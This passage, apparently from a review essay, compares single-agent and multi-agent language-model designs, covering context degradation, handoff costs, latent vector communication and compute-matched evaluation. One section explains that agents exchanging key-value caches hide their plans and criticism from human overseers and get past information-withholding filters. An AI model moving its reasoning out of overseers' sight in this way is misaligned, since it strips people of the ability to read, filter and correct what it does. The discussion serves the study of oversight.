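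The paper also tested the assumption that a model makes perfect use of its context by corrupting the context given to Qwen3-30B. When 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, the single model still did better than the sequential design, but at 70% the sequential design was clearly better. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal. Adding irrelevant sentences did not, and neither did deleting tokens, at least at the heaviest level. A model that made perfect use of the same corrupted text would never have done worse than a pipeline, so the reversals must come from the model's imperfect use of its context.

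In practice, contexts grow long more often than they fill with random tokens. The experiment also left out tools and safety constraints, as Tran and Kiela point out, so it doesn't test what happens when components have access to different information.

### When a long context costs more than a handoff

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) combines the effects of long contexts and handoffs in one mathematical model, which can be used to calculate when the advantage shifts between a single AI model and a handoff. A task consists of $L$ steps, all of which must succeed. A single model carries the whole record, so its error rate rises as the text it must attend to grows, an effect called *context degradation*. A fresh component has a short context but incurs a *handoff tax*, the reliability lost, after accounting for context length, by starting from a summary instead of the full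 record.

Probabilities of success multiply over the steps. Anchan and Sen turn these products into sums by defining the loss of a step that fails with probability $\varepsilon$ as $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$. A small loss is close to the probability of failure, so a loss of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of failing.

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds $k = 400$, and a summary takes $s = 300$. With a context of $c$ tokens, the loss per step is

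$$g(c) = 0.002 + \lambda c, \qquad \lambda = 5 \times 10^{-6}.$$

A step then fails about 1% of the time at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. The handoff tax is $h = 0.02$. Anchan and Sen chose plausible values for all these numbers and did not measure them.

Now compare the single model with a chain in which a fresh component handles each transaction. At transaction $t$, the single model still carries $t-1$ earlier transactions, where the fresh component has a summary. The single model's extra loss is therefore $\lambda\,[k(t-1) - s]$. The chain pays $h$ at every handoff. Adding up from the second transaction to the last gives the chain's advantage:

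$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right).$$

This is positive when

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k} = \frac{2(0.02 + 0.0015)}{0.002} = 21.5.$$

The single model is more likely to get everything right on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and the chain is more likely to do so on longer ones. The choice between them hardly matters near the crossover. At 22 transactions, the formulas give the single model a 51.7% chance and the chain a 52.2% chance. At 50 transactions, the chances are 5.5% for the single model and 22.2% for the chain.

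A handoff after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each component handles $m$ transactions, the handoffs cost about $h/m$ per transaction, while the growth of the context within each component costs about $\lambda k m/2$. On long ledgers the sum is smallest at

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}} = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5.$$

For a ledger of 100 transactions, the model gives these chances of complete success:

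| Transactions per component | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% |
| 100 (a single model) | 0.002% |

The better division also makes the crossover happen earlier. With five transactions per component, the decomposed system is ahead from the eighth transaction under the same assumptions. The figure of 22 therefore applies only to a chain that hands off work too often.

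If the error rate does not rise with context, $\lambda$ is zero and every handoff loses information with no offsetting benefit. Anchan and Sen thus recover Tran and Kiela's conclusion as a special case. They argue that the two camps proved theorems about different error curves but presented them as results about agents.

Whether a model's failure rate rises with longer input can depend on what counts as a failure. In a pilot with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Anchan and Sen placed irrelevant text before short arithmetic problems. The model got the number wrong 5.5% of the time with no added text and 6.0% with about 63,000 tokens of it. But the share of responses missing the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%, even though the number was right in 47 of those 51 responses. The instruction to include that line was at the top of the input, far from the question. Longer input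 might also make a model less likely to follow an instruction about what it must not do, but the pilot tested only a formatting rule.

### A test with measured costs

Anchan and Sen then measured both effects on gpt-oss-20b and used the measurements to predict which system would perform better. They generated 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. Some transactions released or reversed one from three to twelve steps earlier, referring to it only by its identifier. The single model worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the decomposed system, each component handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next component.

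Steps failed more often as the context grew, from 2.7% of the time with less than 2,000 tokens to 11.2% between 8,000 and 10,000 and 70.7% above 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen ran the same five transactions twice on separate ledgers, continuing once from the full conversation and once from a note. Steps that began from a note failed less often, 2.0% of the time compared with 5.2%, because the conversation was about four times as long. After correcting for length, the handoff tax was 0.036, which includes the risk that the note misreports the balance.

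In these measurements, the crossover is at ten transactions. The table shows the share of ledgers with every step correct, excluding percentage fees, which are wrong whenever an earlier balance is wrong.

| Transactions | Single, predicted | Single, observed | Decomposed, predicted | Decomposed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

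The decomposed system also reached the exact final balance more often, on 64%, 18% and 10% of ledgers, compared with 49%, 4% and 0%. The forecast is good, especially since it didn't use the decomposed system's own results.

The evidence is still thin, since it comes from a preprint about one model and one artificial task. No run tested the predicted crossover at ten transactions, because the shortest ledger had 20, and the plausible range for the crossover was 6 to 27. The 95% interval for the handoff tax ran from −0.10 to 0.18, so the tax may have been zero. Anchan and Sen also settled their method of analysis after all the runs had finished.

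Both systems had the same thinking allowance per step, but their total token counts differed. At 20 transactions, the decomposed system generated 1,611 tokens per ledger, twice as many as the single model, mostly because of the notes. At 100 transactions, the two generated about the same number, but the single model processed ten times as much input because it reread its growing conversation at every step.

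The paper pays too little attention to what the notes contained. Anchan and Sen told each component to record the balance, the open holds, and the identifiers and amounts of the last twelve transactions, which is exactly as far back as a later transaction could refer. The low handoff tax therefore depended on someone knowing what the next component would need. This built engineered domain knowledge into the interface, which is the kind of design criticized in the bitter lesson. When nobody knows what will matter later, the tax could be much higher. Components can avoid the problem by passing on the complete state of the task, as they did in a million-step puzzle that Anchan and Sen cite, but many tasks have no compact state to pass.

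The model also predicts that, for a fixed task and handoff tax, the crossover comes later when the language model degrades less with long contexts, which favours single systems. In the invented ledger, halving $\lambda$ moves the crossover from 22 transactions to 42, and dividing it by ten moves it to 202. Anchan and Sen expect every improvement in long-context models to widen the range in which one agent wins. If they are right, a design that divides a task only to keep contexts short will lose its advantage on that task as models improve, much as Sutton's argument suggests.

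The weak point is the assumption that the handoff loss $h$ stays fixed as models improve. A better model may also write better summaries, which would lower $h$. If $h$ and $\lambda$ fell in proportion, the crossover would not move. This work measured only one model, so it can't show which would fall faster.

A single agent may also lose information if it periodically summarises its history and continues from the summary. Anchan and Sen's model classes such an agent as a decomposed system. On tasks long enough to need these summaries, a developer could put the boundary between planner and executor where the agent would have summarised anyway, and lose little extra information.

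### Exchanging vectors instead of text

Developers can reduce the loss at an interface without merging the components by letting models exchange internal state. As a language model reads, each layer stores numbers for every token in a key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to process the text again. A second copy of the same model can load this cache and continue as though it had read the text itself.

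*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system built on this principle that needs no extra training. Its planner, critic, refiner and solver are all copies of one model, and only the solver produces text. Each of the other three feeds its last internal vector back in as its next input, repeats this for a set number of steps, and then passes its cache to the next component.

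With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the results included these:

| Test | Single model | Chain using text | Chain using vectors | Tokens, text | Tokens, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 3,324 | 644 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 64.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% | 3,444 | 1,841 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 68.5% | 72.8% | 75.7% | 4,971 | 1,621 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 76.8% | 81.1% | 86.5% | 5,934 | 2,042 |

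Zou and colleagues' headline gain of up to 14.6% is over a single model. Over the same chain passing text messages, the average gain was 2.8%. In a second arrangement, where specialists report to a summariser, the average gain over text was 4.6%. Across six general tests and three model sizes, the chain's advantage over its text version averaged about 1.4 percentage points, mostly from the two programming tests. The efficiency gains were much larger, with the two arrangements generating 70.8% and 83.7% fewer tokens than their text versions and running about four times as fast. The text chain's lead over the single model in the table doesn't contradict Tran and Kiela, because the chain generated two to three times as many tokens as the single model.

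In theory, the accuracy gain could have been far bigger. Zou and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how models represent concepts, that text may need hundreds of times as many steps to express what a sequence of these vectors can hold. That capacity helps only if the receiving model uses it, which Zhang and Emu (2026) tested in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. They kept the receiver and its question fixed but replaced the incoming message with one the sender had produced for a different question.

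On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, messages from another component raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model by 15.0 points. A message about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so the content accounted for only 6.7. On GSM8K, the same model's accuracy fell by 1.0 point, because the presence of a message lowered it by 6.2 points and the content raised it by 5.2. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the effects on GSM8K were reversed, so the presence of a message raised accuracy and its content lowered it. The GSM8K tests used at most 100 questions, but they are enough to show that a higher score is poor evidence that one component has passed information to another.

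Different models can exchange vectors too, if a trained network translates between them. In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), this network merges a sharing model's cache into that of a receiving model with 0.6 billion parameters. Averaged over four tests, the receiver scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher with the merged cache than with text messages, depending on which of three models shared its cache. In one pairing, writing the text message took 1,312 milliseconds, while merging the caches took 90.

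The text version had no comparable training, however, and most of the improvement did not require knowledge from a different model. The receiver averaged 37.0% alone, 48.0% with a different model's cache, and 46.4% with the cache of a second copy of itself. Fu and colleagues also report that larger receivers gained less.

Later systems send less. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) shrinks the translating network from 956 megabytes to 13 and is designed for models that have processed different text. In early experiments with such models, it gave 23% more exactly correct answers than text and ran 8.5 times as fast. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) passes on the cache of a single layer, 28 to 36 times less data than LatentMAS sends. Its method beat the better of two earlier vector methods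 by up to 23.3 points but was only about as accurate as text.

One layer's cache is part of the full cache, so by the data processing inequality it cannot hold more information about the answer. The receiver did better with the single layer's cache because it does not make full use of what it receives. For the same reason, a good summary can work better than a long record.

On this evidence, readable messages take considerable time and computation but reduce accuracy only slightly. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters in LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache, and most of the tests were short questions. A company that pays for every token would still have a reason to switch away from readable messages.

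Components in LatentMAS pass each other a cache instead of text. Each can take up to 80 steps without producing text, so the planner, critic and refiner can take up to 240 in total before the solver writes anything. The critic can still correct the plan, but human overseers can't read the plan or the criticism. Drexler asks that a planner put its plan in a form other components can interpret, and a cache meets that condition even though people can't read it.

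Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that turns the silent steps into text. The next component still acts on the vectors, so a reviewer would have to trust that the translation left out nothing important. An overseer could also swap messages, as Zhang and Emu did, to test whether a message affects the result, but this would not reveal what the message means.

Designers sometimes want an interface to withhold information. They may want to keep private data from a component that can send email, or keep a critic from seeing the planner's argument for its plan. Passing a full cache bypasses these limits, because the cache contains the sender's entire input as well as its reasoning. A person or a filter can delete a sentence from a text message, but nobody can identify the corresponding numbers in a cache by reading it.

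Passing vectors instead of text would also give overseers less choice of critics. With text, a developer can bring in a critic from another company, which may not share the planner's blind spots, but with vectors, someone must first train a translator for that pair of models. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which classifies methods of this kind, notes that a Qwen model with 5,120-dimensional vectors cannot directly use a cache from a Llama model with 4,096-dimensional vectors.

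Tampering also becomes harder to notice. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern that breaks if anyone alters a cache on its way between components. The watermark can confirm that the cache arrived unaltered, but it doesn't help an overseer judge whether the component should have sent it.

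## The cost of coordination in comparisons at equal computation

Dividing a task among agents usually multiplies the computation. If $K$ agents work for $T$ rounds, the system makes about $KT$ calls to a model, while a single attempt makes one. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of collaboration with the effect of extra computation, and the extra computation accounts for a good part of the reported advantage of multi-agent systems.

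### One attempt, several votes or equal tokens

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyses an experiment in which Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer a question and then debate it. These are the averages over 14 pairings of a model with a test:

| System | Calls, roughly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 67.0% |
| Vote among five answers | 5 | 74.7% |
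| Debate among five agents | 10 | 71.5% |

Debate scores 4.5 points higher than a single run but about three points lower than *self-consistency*, which samples several answers from one model independently and takes the most common. The five answers in that vote are the debaters' own first answers, so voting before the discussion would have given the better result.

Five votes also cost far less than the debate. Suppose one sample uses $c$ tokens of prompt and $\ell$ tokens of answer. From the second round on, each debater also reads the $K-1$ answers that the others gave in the previous round. Measured in single samples, the whole debate costs

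$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}.$$

If the prompt and the answer are equally long, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as $10 + 20 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 20$ samples. Under that assumption, the vote outperformed the debate with a quarter of the tokens.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a comparison at roughly equal tokens, using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Three rounds of debate among five copies scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error. But the debaters unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples, so an overseer should be wary of treating agreement among debating agents as a sign that they are right.

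A simple model shows how discussion can reduce accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are right before a round. Suppose a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability $a$, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability $b$. The round changes the share by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is negative when $p > a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, discussion helps agents that start below 75% and hurts those that start above it. Real agents' switching rates probably depend on how many of the others agree with them, which this model ignores.

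### How many reported gains survive

*PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) applies these distinctions to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 3.2 points below a single greedy run, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 5.1 points below baselines that sampled several answers. In the two studies that matched a resource such as thinking tokens or iterations, the average deficit was 1.2 points.

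The studies reported both a greedy and a sampled baseline for 318 comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the greedy baseline in 123 of them, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of these 53 leads over the greedy baseline were small enough to be noise. In the other 70, the system beat both baselines, but this doesn't establish a benefit from coordination because the sampled baseline may have used fewer tokens.

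These averages cannot be used to estimate how often published gains are spurious, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Results also depend on who runs the test. The developers of one method reported an 8.9-point lead over their own baselines, but a later audit found the same method 2.4 points behind.

All of this concerns agents that see the same evidence. Discussion between such agents cannot add information, by the data processing argument. But many safety designs deliberately give components different information. *PACE* tests that case with 200 synthetic problems in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five see evidence that favours a decoy, and each also sees a different part of the evidence for the right choice.

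Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among 30 samples that used nearly the same amount of computation. This difference is not clear evidence that communication helped, because guessing would have scored 25% and agents that received messages about unrelated problems scored 24.8%. The same model scored 92.5% when it read all the evidence itself, and it used 777 tokens compared with 23,604 for the debate. All five agents disclosed everything they knew in only 6% of problems. A stronger model might share evidence much better, but the experiment shows that allowing agents to communicate does not ensure that they share the necessary facts.

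### Rules for a fair comparison

*PACE* requires different evidence to refute a claimed gain than to establish one. A baseline that does as well without using more resources is enough to refute the claim. Establishing a gain requires comparison with a baseline that had at least as much of each resource being compared. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that researchers should report: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or external checkers. If one system may run code or consult a verifier, the other should have the same access.

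Researchers should also count the computation used to find a design. Someone who tries 20 arrangements of agents and reports the best may have picked the luckiest. In a simulation where no arrangement had a real advantage, ignoring the search produced a false success 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% under a stricter procedure.

A design that restricts information needs at least two baselines. Comparing it with a vote among agents under the same restrictions shows whether communication helps. Comparing it with a single model that has all the evidence shows how much the restriction lowers performance, which was 74 points in the experiment above.

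### Parallel and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: workers that never communicate, workers under a coordinator, peers that debate, and a hybrid of the last two. The study tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

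| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%, but the effect differed between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft, however, takes a short sequence of steps, and a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to the only work that was necessary.

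Communication does not explain most of the gain on financial tasks. Workers that never exchanged messages achieved the 57% gain, so parallel research alone could produce more than two-thirds of the best team's improvement. Kim and colleagues did not include a vote among single agents, which would have been the natural comparison.

The computation was also less equal than the study suggests. It describes total reasoning tokens as matched, but teams with a coordinator took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent took 7.2. The two had almost the same success rate, yet the teams achieved less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they can't have used the same number of tokens. *PACE* treats the study as matching the limit on iterations.

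Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict performance from the model, the task and the type of coordination. On held-out configurations it explained about 37% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.373$). A version that used only the model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents reached 0.360, so their detailed measurements of coordination added little. The full formula picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but they had fitted it to other configurations from the same benchmarks. It predicted success rates poorly when they held out a whole benchmark, as would be the case for a developer with a new kind of task.

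They also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This would strengthen the case against decomposed designs, since better models pass that threshold on more tasks. The journal version of the study is titled *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*. But the 45% figure is unreliable, because it is the ratio of two coefficients, one indistinguishable from zero and the other no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The office tasks also contradict it, since a team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The general tendency is still plausible, as the model of switching answers shows, and the threshold correctly predicted whether extra agents would help in 94% of the 16 pairings of a model with software repair or command-line tasks.

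Coordination takes more computation in larger teams. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that ten agents would need about 157 turns. In a different setting, building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use *per agent* was lowest with about eight agents. Total use kept rising as the team grew, so this isn't evidence that eight agents use fewer tokens than one.

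### How teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, which failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task specification |
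| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores what another told it |
| Verification | 23.5% | Nobody checks the result adequately |

They developed the categories from 150 of the records, and their annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes older shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%.

The table doesn't measure the cost of dividing work, because it has no single-agent control. A single agent can also disobey its instructions or skip a check. Only the middle group clearly requires more than one agent.

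Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better base models will not be enough to remove these failures, just as an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. Some evidence points against this prediction. *MASLab* (2025) examined the AgentVerse framework running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On two of three tests, more than half of the failures occurred because the model did not produce output in the required format, a mistake that stronger models make less often.

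*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that serve different people and hold private information. It adds categories of failure, such as one agent having a capability that the others never discover. Designers who hide information between components for safety should expect such failures as well as the familiar ones.

### A decomposition made by experts

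In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that design their own teams of agents. On most tests, a vote among five samples from one model did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. With GPT-5 on web research, for example, the vote scored 83.9% for $67, while MAS-Zero, one of the frameworks, scored 71.6% for $1,370. The clearest exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where MAS-Zero scored 38.2% to the vote's 33.9% but cost eleven times as much.

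Much of the apparent collaboration between agents was redundant. Half of the 14 workflows that the framework AFlow produced ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, a method known as self-consistency. In DyLAN, which assigns expert roles, agents running on GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Replacing the experts with identical general assistants raised accuracy on science questions from 53.4% to 54.4%.

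To test whether the choice of tasks explained the poor results, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that should suit a team. Each problem contains price tables for several companies and the share trades of two to six investors. The system must work out when each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, then name the investor who could have done so first or last.

Their own design for this task used what they knew about it. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. Another extracts the relevant dates and prices, and a third calculates with those extracts alone. An ordinary Python program runs the steps for all investors in parallel and makes the final comparison. The results with GPT-5 were as follows:

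| System | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 48.5% | $147 |
| Vote among five samples | 57.0% | $478 |
| ADAS (automated) | 20.2% | $427 |
| MAS-Zero (automated) | 33.8% | $9,239 |
| DyLAN (automated) | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| MAS-Orchestra (automated) | 63.0% | $910 |
| Expert design | 96.5% | $555 |

The expert design cost 16% more than the vote and raised accuracy by almost 40 points. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it raised accuracy from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the vote's cost. With GPT-4o, accuracy barely changed, from 22.1% to 22.6%, because the model kept making retrieval and calculation errors within the steps.

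Compounding errors could produce this pattern. If a problem needed six independent steps, a model that got each step right 78% of the time would solve the whole problem about 22.5% of the time, and one that got each step right 99.4% of the time would solve it about 96.5% of the time. Dividing the work well helps little until the model can do each part reliably.

The comparison falls short of the rules above in one respect because, as *PACE* points out, the two sides did not have the same tools. The expert design had a program to coordinate the work and compare the results. A fairer test would have let GPT-5 write and run its own code. It is also unclear how much the short contexts contributed. Jwalapuram and colleagues mention more than 50,000 tokens of price data but elsewhere estimate the average problem at about 4,300 tokens, which is not long for GPT-5.

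The result fits poorly with the bitter lesson but doesn't refute it. The winning structure relied on human domain knowledge, because people decided which calculations the problem required and in what order. The automated frameworks came closer to Sutton's advice to build in methods of discovery, but they lost, in one case at nearly 17 times the cost. However, Sutton expects human knowledge to win early, and the search here was small. With GPT-5, ADAS tried only ten rounds of designs for this task, and the validation set had only 16 problems.

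The strongest of the three models gained the most, which is evidence against the idea that structure helps only weak models. But stronger models can't keep gaining more indefinitely, because a single model that reached 96.5% by itself could gain almost nothing from the expert design.

The gain also does not carry over to decomposed designs in general. The expert pipeline was more accurate because its division into parts matched the structure of the calculation. A rule that one component must approve another's plan doesn't encode any knowledge of the task, so developers have no similar reason to expect it to raise accuracy. The harm it prevents would have to justify the extra calls.

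## Hand-built workflows that newer general models made unnecessary

Several hand-built workflows that once raised scores, such as the expert design for share-trade questions, have since lost their advantage to newer models, some within months.

The process usually starts when a developer notices a weakness, such as a model losing track of a long task, and adds a step to the harness to compensate. The next model rarely has the problem, but the step is still there. Suppose the weakness causes a model to fail a share $w$ of its tasks. The added step rescues a fraction $r$ of those failures. It also spoils a fraction $c$ of the tasks that the model would have completed, perhaps because it rules out a better method. The step then changes the success rate by

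$$r\,w - c\,(1-w),$$

which is positive only when $w > c/(r+c)$. With $r = 0.5$ and $c = 0.05$, the step adds 17 points when the weakness affects 40% of tasks, but costs about two points when it affects 5%. The developer also pays for the extra time and tokens in both cases.

### Choosing programs for the informatics olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the clearest example. It compares two of the company's systems on the same six problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, with both systems limited to the contest's 50 submissions per problem.

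OpenAI entered the olympiad with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 trained further on programming. Its engineers split each problem into its separately scored subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs, and the workflow grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, which the engineers had tuned on earlier olympiads. It then submitted programs from the top-ranked groups, cycling through the subtasks from hardest to easiest.

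This system scored 213 points out of 600, while submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The system had therefore generated good programs, but its hand-built selection step recovered little more than a quarter of the 206 points that random selection missed.

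OpenAI then gave the complete problems to o3, a later model trained with more reinforcement learning. For each problem, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. The table also shows ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site.

| System | IOI 2024 points | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without the selection workflow | 156 | 1807 |
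| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | not reported | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full workflow | 213 | 2214 |
| o3 without the workflow | 395.64 | 2724 |

On Codeforces, the full workflow added 407 points, and a simple filter accounted for 285 of them. The more elaborate parts added the other 122, a modest gain even before o3 replaced the workflow.

OpenAI attributes o3's success partly to a behavior that emerged in training. When a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second program that is simpler but slower, and compares the two programs' outputs. OpenAI acknowledges that this partly reproduces the strategy its engineers had designed for o1-ioi. Checking candidate programs against tests was still useful, but o3 did much of it without instructions.

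The comparison shows that o3 could win gold without the old workflow, but not that the workflow would have held o3 back, because OpenAI did not report how o3 would have scored with it. People also still chose a procedure for selecting among o3's programs, which was to sample 1,024 and keep the 50 that took the most computation, though this procedure requires no knowledge of programming.

Workflows of this kind also remain useful for weaker models, which many developers use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA system that generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in rotation. With this system, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, a first for an open model.

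### Grid puzzles and research mathematics

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness from the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly, raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

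An independent researcher, Johan Land, did much better in February 2026. His system, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), collects up to 29 independent answers from three companies' models. Some answers come from reading the puzzle as text, some from viewing it as an image, and some from writing a program to solve it. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each review all the answers and their reasoning and pick a first and second choice. A points system turns these choices into the two final attempts. The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72.

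On the public puzzles, for which Land had full records, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. A vote among the same answers would have solved 120. The judges' selections added seven, and an answer they composed themselves added one. In one puzzle, 12 answers agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, but the judges included the only correct answer in their two attempts.

Land's failed experiments bear more directly on the bitter lesson. He tried splitting the work into stages, first identifying the objects in the grid, then the transformation, then the solution. The handoffs between stages were brittle, and the answers became less varied. He also tried telling the models to look for symmetry, rotation and other common patterns. The more a prompt prescribed, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. Land thinks the models put effort into following the template and that a shared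 template led them to the same mistakes. He ran no controlled comparison at equal computation, so this explanation is a conjecture. But his successful design already followed much of Sutton's advice, because it searched widely and gave the models little guidance on how to solve a puzzle.

Land predicted that newer models would narrow his lead, and within months Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.6 Sol had passed his score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 91.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. Even the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 78.1%. Land expected his method to raise the scores of stronger models too, though by less, and it could add at most 4.2 points to GPT-6.2's score.

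FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, seems to offer a similar case. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built for mathematical research, reportedly scored 48%, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6%. But Astra was scored on a corrected set of problems, so part of the difference may come from the corrections. The two scores also come from different underlying models, so we can't tell from them how much the co-mathematician's workflow helped or whether it would have helped Astra.

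### Fixed steps and free agents

In software repair, a fixed workflow once made up for skills that models lacked. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a system must fix 500 real faults in existing programs. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it tested the model with Agentless, then the best open-source harness, which takes a model through set steps instead of letting it choose its actions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in late 2024, the best result at the time, with only a command line and a text editor. The model decided which files to open, what to change and what to run. Anthropic later built its programming agent, Claude Code, on the same two tools.

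This history is consistent with the bitter lesson, but it is weaker evidence than the olympiad because it doesn't compare the two harnesses on the same model. A fixed workflow may have remained the better choice for models that weren't trained to use tools.

Ethan Mollick, who studies how organisations use AI, compared the same two approaches in a small test described in One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*. Manus, an agent built on Claude, relied on hundreds of lines of hand-written instructions, including detailed ones for making a to-do list. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent by reinforcement learning on the quality of finished work. Mollick asked both for a graph comparing the best human and computer chess players over time. Both produced one, but ChatGPT agent found more credible sources for Deep Blue's rating. When he asked for the graph as a working Excel file,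 ChatGPT agent's file worked, while the one from Manus had errors.

Mollick expected ChatGPT agent to improve faster because it needed only more chips and examples, whereas Manus needed more careful crafting. He overstated the difference, since Manus could also improve whenever Anthropic released a better Claude. Manus's instructions would hold it back only if they stopped suiting the newer model and its developers failed to remove them. Mollick did not claim to know which agent was better, and two related tasks could not have shown this.

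### What Anthropic's engineers removed

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described removing parts of his own harness for building complete applications. He wrote that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". That assumption may be wrong from the start or become wrong when a new model arrives.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its context filled up, so engineers periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent from a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and let one session run from start to finish. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the leftover resets as "dead weight".

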